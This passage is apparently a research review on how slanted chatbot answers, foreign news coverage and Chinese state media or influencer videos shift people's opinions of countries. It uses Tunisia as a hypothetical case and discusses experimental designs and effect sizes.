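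The warnings reduced the shift, but the figure of "about half" is less certain than it seems. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average shift without a warning was about 8 points, and the warnings reduced it by about 2, which would be a quarter. The researchers got "about half" by calculating the percentage reduction for each topic and then averaging those percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

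Warnings worked in these two studies but not in the writing experiment, which may be partly because the writing experiment had too few people. A 28% reduction in a half-point shift is 0.14 points. If the standard deviation of the answers is 1, detecting that reduction takes about 408 people per group, even when earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7. The writing experiment had 1,097 people in at least four groups, so probably fewer than 300 in each. It could easily have missed a 28% reduction, though probably not a 50% one.

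The tasks also differ, because someone arguing with a chatbot can treat it as an opponent and look for flaws in its argument, while someone writing an essay with an AI assistant is producing sentences in their own name and may come to believe them. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their opinions to match their essay, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's arguments fresher in mind. A warning about the assistant does little to prevent any of these effects.

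Reading about Tunisia falls somewhere in between, since a reader neither argues nor writes. Readers also have less reason to be on guard. The warnings that worked were that the chatbot leaned towards the other party's views, or that people can prompt chatbots to persuade. With latent bias about a country, there is usually no rival party, and often no one is trying to persuade the reader. An accurate warning would have to read something like "this model gives terrorism too much space when it describes Tunisia", and none of these experiments tested one like that. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is closer to the general message that had no effect.

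Noticing the slant unaided may not help readers much either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), people who recognised that their chatbot was biased were influenced no less than those who did not. This is only a correlation, and the strongly partisan answers that swayed people may also have made the bias easier to spot.

Warnings can also do harm. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the chatbot defended the view of most economists, and the strongest warning reduced the share of people who abandoned their misconception from 34% to 22%. Similarly, a reader who distrusts everything a chatbot writes about Tunisia will reject its accurate statements too.

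### Would the shifts be larger or smaller for countries?

Most Americans know little about Tunisia, which is a reason to expect larger shifts than in the experiments on familiar political issues. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) quotes Karell as saying that the history experiment probably found an effect because the two events were obscure. Karell would have expected no effect with the September 11 attacks. The experiment didn't include a famous event, so this is a guess.

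Other evidence gives the guess some support. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found that biased AI search answers strongly affected opinions of ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The effect was weaker among people who had encountered the system before. Fisher and colleagues' participants discussed obscure topics, including whether a country should act alone in foreign affairs. About 81% opened by asking what the topic was, and a student would probably start the same way with Tunisia. The biased chatbots influenced even people who had known nothing about the topic, so they can shape a first opinion as well as change an existing one.

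But familiarity with a subject doesn't always protect people. Potter and colleagues found a shift in support for Biden and Trump, even though American voters had already heard a great deal about both. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who knew less about a topic were more influenced than others by summaries about benefits, but no more influenced by summaries about harms. A grim description of Tunisia is more like a summary about harms.

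Questions about a country can also match the text more closely than the questions in the history experiment did. Readers of a summary about 1919 had to apply it to strikes today before their answers could change, while someone who reads that attacks are common in Tunisia can use that directly when rating Tunisia's safety.

There are also good reasons to expect smaller shifts. The images of famous countries such as Switzerland hardly change from year to year, so one more text is unlikely to matter much. This argument is weaker for a little-known country such as Tunisia. We can also infer little from a stable national average about people who have just read about a country, because most of the public hasn't done so in any given week.

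It is harder to judge how low interest in a subject affects whether a text changes readers' opinions. In the history experiment, the researchers paid people to read and excluded those who spent less than 30 seconds on a text. Outside an experiment, a person with no interest in Tunisia may skim the AI's answer or never ask. Yet people who don't care about a subject are less likely to check a claim or argue with it. Low interest may therefore do little to prevent a shift in opinion in the first few minutes but make it fade sooner. The history experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers measured opinions only right after reading.

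Beliefs about countries also differ from opinions about policy. A summary that makes strikes look justified bears directly on whether strikes are appropriate, while a text about terrorism bears on only part of what people think of Tunisia. It could make the country seem much less safe but barely change readers' overall rating of it. However, party loyalty makes many policy opinions harder to change, and few Americans have a comparable loyalty to a view of Tunisia.

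Repetition could make small shifts matter more. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell saying the effects "could compound" for people who often look up facts with chatbots. This seems doubtful for any one country, such as Tunisia, because most people rarely ask about it and a second answer would largely repeat the first. Compounding is more plausible for a general belief, such as that African countries are dangerous, because answers about many different countries could reinforce it.

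A shift larger than 0.14 is therefore most likely when researchers measure a specific belief about a little-known country, such as how dangerous Tunisia is, soon after people read the text, and least likely when they measure overall favourability towards a well-known country like France.

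## What foreign news and state media do to views of a country

Most experiments with AI text have measured opinions about claims, policies or history. Studies of foreign news and state media have measured opinions of the country itself. These studies used newspaper articles, television clips and TikTok videos rather than AI text, so they show how media can affect a country's image but not how much a chatbot would change it.

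### Negative coverage and cooler feelings

In 2004, Wayne Wanta, Guy Golan and Cheolhan Lee compared news coverage of individual countries with Americans' views of them in a survey. Wanta (2008) describes the results in *Applying agenda-setting research in an international context*. The more coverage a country received, the more likely respondents were to think it was vitally important to the United States. The more negative the coverage, the less warmly they rated the country on a "feeling thermometer". Positive and neutral coverage were not related to these ratings.

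This is only a correlation, and foreign policy could explain part of it. Wanta cites research arguing that American media cover allies more positively than enemies. If the government is in conflict with a country, journalists may write about that country more harshly and the public may dislike it more, even if the articles change nobody's mind.

*Can Attention to International News Predict Feelings Toward Foreign Countries?* (2007) found that in a 1998 survey, Americans' attention to international news hardly predicted how they evaluated 12 countries, once the analysis accounted for factors other than the media. This is compatible with the result from Wanta's team, who compared countries rather than people with different levels of attention to the news. Someone who ignores the news may still hear the same grim things about Iraq from friends and politicians. But the 2007 result is also what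 we would see if news coverage had no effect, and only an experiment can distinguish these explanations.

### Four countries in the newspaper

David Perry ran some of the early experiments on this question. In *The Mass Media and Audience Generalization about Groups of Foreign Countries* (1986), he randomly assigned 150 American students to groups to test whether news about one nation influenced what they inferred about whole groups of countries. A study of AI text could similarly have people read about Tunisia and then ask them about North Africa.

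Brewer, Graf and Willnat (2003), in *Priming or Framing*, tested newspaper-style articles, which are closer in form to a chatbot's answer than any video is. In early 2000, 199 American students rated Libya, Iran, Mexico and Colombia. About two weeks later, they read two articles of 400 to 500 words each and rated the countries again. Some read that Libya and Iran sponsored terrorism, and others read that Mexico and Colombia were American allies in the war on drugs. Two more groups read about terrorism or drugs inside the United States, and a control group read about computers and the euro.

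The researchers tested whether the articles changed the standards students used to judge a country. If reading about Iran's support for terrorism made students judge Iran by that standard, those who most wanted to fight terrorism should have turned against Iran more than the others. This happened with Iran, and the equivalent happened with Mexico and Colombia, but not with Libya. The articles about terrorism and drugs at home had no detectable effect of this kind on views of any of the four countries.

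Libya is an exception only by this test. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average rating fell from 0.40 to 0.32 among students who read about its support for terrorism, and from 0.43 to 0.41 among students who read nothing about terrorism. The extra drop of 0.06 is about 0.3 standard deviations, the largest for any of the four countries. Reading about Libya's support for terrorism seems to have lowered students' ratings of the country whatever they thought about fighting terrorism.

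The results for Mexico suggest that favourable text can lower a country's ratings. The articles presented Mexico as an ally in the war on drugs, yet its average rating fell by 0.05 among students who read them, compared with 0.02 among students who read nothing about drugs. The paper estimates that the articles raised Mexico's rating by about 0.07 among the strongest supporters of the war on drugs and lowered it by about 0.14 among those who supported it least. Someone who thinks the war is a mistake has little reason to admire Mexico for joining it. However, only 42 students read these articles. The standard error printed for the difference between supporters and opponents is also too large for the reported significance level, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

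### A copy of TikTok

Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, ran a much larger experiment. They built an app that looked and worked like TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. The app showed real TikTok videos, which differed by group. One group saw videos from Chinese state media, such as the international broadcaster CGTN. Another saw videos from pro-China influencers, who post flattering content about China and have no open tie to its government. A placebo group saw only nature or entertainment videos.

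The researchers drew the China videos at random from a pool of 89 by state media and 67 by influencers. They had built the pool by sampling videos in proportion to their view counts and removing unsuitable ones, such as those not in English.

A fifth of the participants had to watch every video they were shown. The rest could skip videos, as on the real app, and their feeds mixed videos about China with nature and entertainment videos. Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion of China on a four-point scale from very favourable to very unfavourable. They also answered questions about its economy, political system and culture, and the researchers combined these answers into three indices measured in standard deviations.

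| Difference from the placebo group | Influencers, forced | Influencers, free choice | State media, forced | State media, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability (four-point scale) | +0.17 | +0.21 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Economy (standard deviations) | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Political system (standard deviations) | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Culture (standard deviations) | +0.24 | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.03 |

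Influencers produced statistically significant improvements on every measure. The 0.21-point rise in favourability is roughly d = 0.2, slightly more than the 0.14 for GPT-4o's default history summaries. State media had no significant effect on any of the three indices but lowered favourability. The drop was the same size in the free-choice and forced groups, but it was significant only in the free-choice group. The forced group was about a quarter as large, so the result there could be due to chance.

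Backlash is when a message moves people's views in the opposite direction to the one it promotes. The researchers hadn't expected it, and before collecting the data they had predicted that both the state media and the influencer videos would make people more favourable to China. The participants' emotions suggest that the backlash was real, since those who watched state media felt more upset than the placebo group, while those who watched influencers did not.

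Neither kind of video changed what people did when they were offered a link to an Amnesty International petition that commemorated the protesters killed in Beijing in 1989 and condemned the Chinese government. About the same proportion followed the link in every group, as the researchers had predicted. The petition is a narrow test of whether the change in opinion matters, because someone can admire Shenzhen's skyline and still condemn the killings. A question about buying a Chinese car might have given a different result.

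#### Which videos worked

The most persuasive influencer videos mostly showed a prosperous, modern China. One was a travel guide to Chengdu, and another showed an electric family car. The video with the highest estimated effect showed a Chinese influencer claiming that China has no homelessness and explaining why. State media videos with large negative estimated effects included the foreign ministry's response to American tariffs and Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. Incerti and colleagues conclude that criticism of the United States and displays of Chinese power caused the backlash.

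This is plausible, but the video with the most negative estimate showed a Chinese policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road. Each participant saw several videos, so the estimate for each video partly reflects the others in the same feed. The monkey video's estimate may be so negative because the video appeared among speeches about tariffs.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a video's content from the effect of its source. The state media videos carried a label and covered different subjects from the influencers' videos. Participants also knew before agreeing to take part that they might see material from the Chinese government, which could have made them warier of the labelled videos. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same video with and without the label. *Soft Power of International News Media* (Yuan, 2017) used this kind of design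 with news about China for American audiences. It varied whether the source was Chinese or American independently of whether the story was positive or negative.

### The effect of a minute when people can skip

When participants can skip videos, they choose how much they see, which makes the effect of watching harder to measure. If one participant already likes China and watches three minutes of videos about it, while another dislikes China and skips them all, the first will rate China higher afterwards even if the videos had no effect. Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers would therefore exaggerate the influencers' effect.

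Incerti and colleagues avoided this by comparing the averages of everyone in each randomly assigned group. The influencer feed group's average includes even people who skipped every video about China, so the difference of 0.21 points is the effect of being offered the videos.

The effect per minute is this difference divided by the difference in viewing time:

effect per minute = difference in average favourability / difference in average minutes of China videos watched.

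The placebo group saw no China videos. The paper estimates an effect of about 0.1 points per minute of influencer video and −0.05 points per minute of state media. The first estimate implies that people offered influencer videos watched roughly two minutes (0.21 / 2.1 = 0.1). Economists call these instrumental variables estimates. The random assignment is the "instrument" because it changes how much people watch and doesn't depend on what they already think.

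The method assumes that the feed affects opinions only through the minutes people spend watching. This may not be quite true for state media. Someone could see the label, get annoyed and skip the video after two seconds. Their viewing time would be close to zero, but their opinion of China might have fallen.

The effect per minute is also an average and shouldn't be applied to longer viewing. At 0.1 points per minute, an hour would raise favourability by six points, which is impossible on a four-point scale. Even within the experiment, the effect doesn't seem to have been constant. People in the forced group watched for four minutes and moved by 0.17 points, or about 0.04 per minute. The first minute may matter more than the fourth, or people may be more receptive to videos when they can skip those that bore or irritate them.

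Researchers could study AI-generated text in the same way. They could randomly assign people to a search page with a skewed or a balanced AI summary of Tunisia, let them read as much as they liked, and record how long the summary stayed on the screen. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of offering the skewed summary instead of the balanced one. Offering a summary is closer to what happens outside an experiment than making everyone read to the end.

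### Chinese state television in 19 countries

In 2022, Mattingly, Incerti and four colleagues tested Chinese state media on people outside the United States. Their results, published in 2025, showed that it persuaded viewers rather than causing a backlash. The Diplomat's *China’s Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), an account by a member of the team, reports that 6,276 people took part in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch two Chinese government videos, two American ones, one of each, or two nature videos. Participants then said whether they preferred China's or America's political and economic models.

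| Videos watched | Preferred China's political model | Preferred China's economic model |
|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
| One Chinese and one American | 32% | 40% |
| Two Chinese | 54% | 58% |

If opinions follow a bell curve, a rise from 16% to 54% is a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of the TikTok influencers on favourability. The American videos had much less effect. In *Chinese State Media Abroad*, an analysis of an earlier version of the paper, Mazzocco (2023) reports that they raised preference for the American political model by eight percentage points, and suggests that the effect may be smaller partly because most people already preferred that model.

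The Chinese videos shifted opinion most in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. People in the Middle East, North Africa and the richer democracies were among the least receptive. But The Diplomat states that participants in Australia, Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom "still collectively preferred" China's models after watching one video from each side. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where only 32% of all participants in that group preferred China's political model. The author probably means that opinion in these countries moved towards China.

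Many participants knew little about China, which would have made their views easier to change. Of those who saw only nature videos, 43% believed that China has a democratic political system and 25% that all Chinese adults vote for their national leader. The Chinese videos also raised people's ratings of China on questions about democracy, which covered free speech and universal suffrage. The videos therefore made people's beliefs about Chinese democracy less accurate, even though, according to The Diplomat, the information in them was accurate, if slanted.

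The 38-percentage-point change does not measure the effect of slant alone. The comparison group watched nature videos rather than a balanced documentary about China, so part of the change may come from learning anything at all about the country. The question also made people choose between two countries, and the Chinese videos lowered their opinion of how well the American system performs, so some of the change came from a worse view of the United States.

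The change may also have been brief. Participants answered after watching, and neither The Diplomat nor Mazzocco mentions a later survey. Mazzocco calls for research on long-term exposure. Incerti and colleagues say nobody knows how long the effects of their TikTok videos last.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China Wants Your Attention, Please* reports that China's biggest state outlets, apart from the news agency Xinhua, have not gained noticeable audiences in most countries. In surveys from 2020 to 2022, opinions of China turned sharply negative in places such as Sweden, South Korea and Australia. This doesn't contradict the experiment, since so few people in those countries watch China's state channels.

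### Why state media persuaded in one experiment and backfired in the other

Mattingly and Incerti worked on both experiments, which used real Chinese state media videos labeled with their source. But the experiments had different participants, videos, questions and dates, any of which could have contributed to the opposite results.

The 19 countries did not include the United States. Americans might resist Chinese state media more than others do, just as people in Canada and the United Kingdom resisted it more than people in Kenya and Nigeria did. But that would only explain why favourability rose less among Americans, and would not explain why it fell.

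The content better explains the fall. In 2022, participants watched videos that promoted China's system, for example by showing how it had reduced poverty or responded to people's demands. The TikTok videos included officials criticising the participants' own country. Such attacks may work well on people elsewhere. NSI's *IIJO CART Red Teaming Report* (2021) describes experiments in which propaganda by America's rivals lowered opinions of the United States in Taiwan and southeastern Europe. A video of a Chinese official denouncing American tariffs may lower a Kenyan's opinion of the United States but an American's opinion of China.

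Another difference is that the main TikTok question was about favourability, while the earlier experiment's was about which country's system people preferred. In the forced TikTok group, people who watched state media agreed slightly more than the placebo group that China's political system is responsive to its people, even though their favourability towards China was, if anything, lower. With so many questions, this could be a chance result. But viewers could also come away from a video thinking that a government is both effective and hostile.

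Timing may also have mattered, because the TikTok experiment took place in 2025, during a tariff dispute between the two countries. Researchers could separate most of these explanations by showing both sets of videos to Americans and Kenyans, with and without labels, and asking everyone the same questions.

### From videos to chatbot answers

Favourable coverage of a country can lower people's opinion of it, as the state media videos did and the articles about Mexico may have done. Researchers who test AI text should therefore look for shifts in both directions. Brewer and colleagues tested their main predictions only in the direction they expected, and researchers who did the same with AI text could mistake a backlash for no effect.

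Backlash seems less likely with an ordinary chatbot answer about Tunisia, because the answer won't usually criticise the reader's own country and few readers will suspect the chatbot of working for Tunisia or its enemies. A Chinese chatbot's answer about American tariffs is closer to the TikTok case, since it may both criticise the reader's country and be visibly linked to China.

State media in the training data can make a model's answers more favourable to China's government, but readers see only the chatbot's name, with no label for the government source. In this respect, the answers are more like an influencer's video than one from CGTN. If the label caused part of the backlash on TikTok, an unlabelled answer might persuade people who would reject the same message from state television. But the experiments that changed only what people knew about an AI text's source found little effect,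 so the content may matter more than the label.

The effects of AI-generated text are unlikely to be the same size. Both large experiments were about China, a powerful country that many people already have opinions about, and the videos came from people who wanted to make it look good. A chatbot's default description of Tunisia isn't meant to promote the country, but its readers probably know less about Tunisia than about China. The video format may matter less, since a long text did about as well as a video in *Let's Get Reel*.

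Incerti and colleagues describe earlier research in which CGTN was most persuasive to the people least likely to watch it, while those who chose to watch already liked China, which limits the channel's influence. Someone who asks a chatbot about China, however, has chosen the subject but usually not the slant, so a slanted answer can reach people who would never have turned on CGTN.
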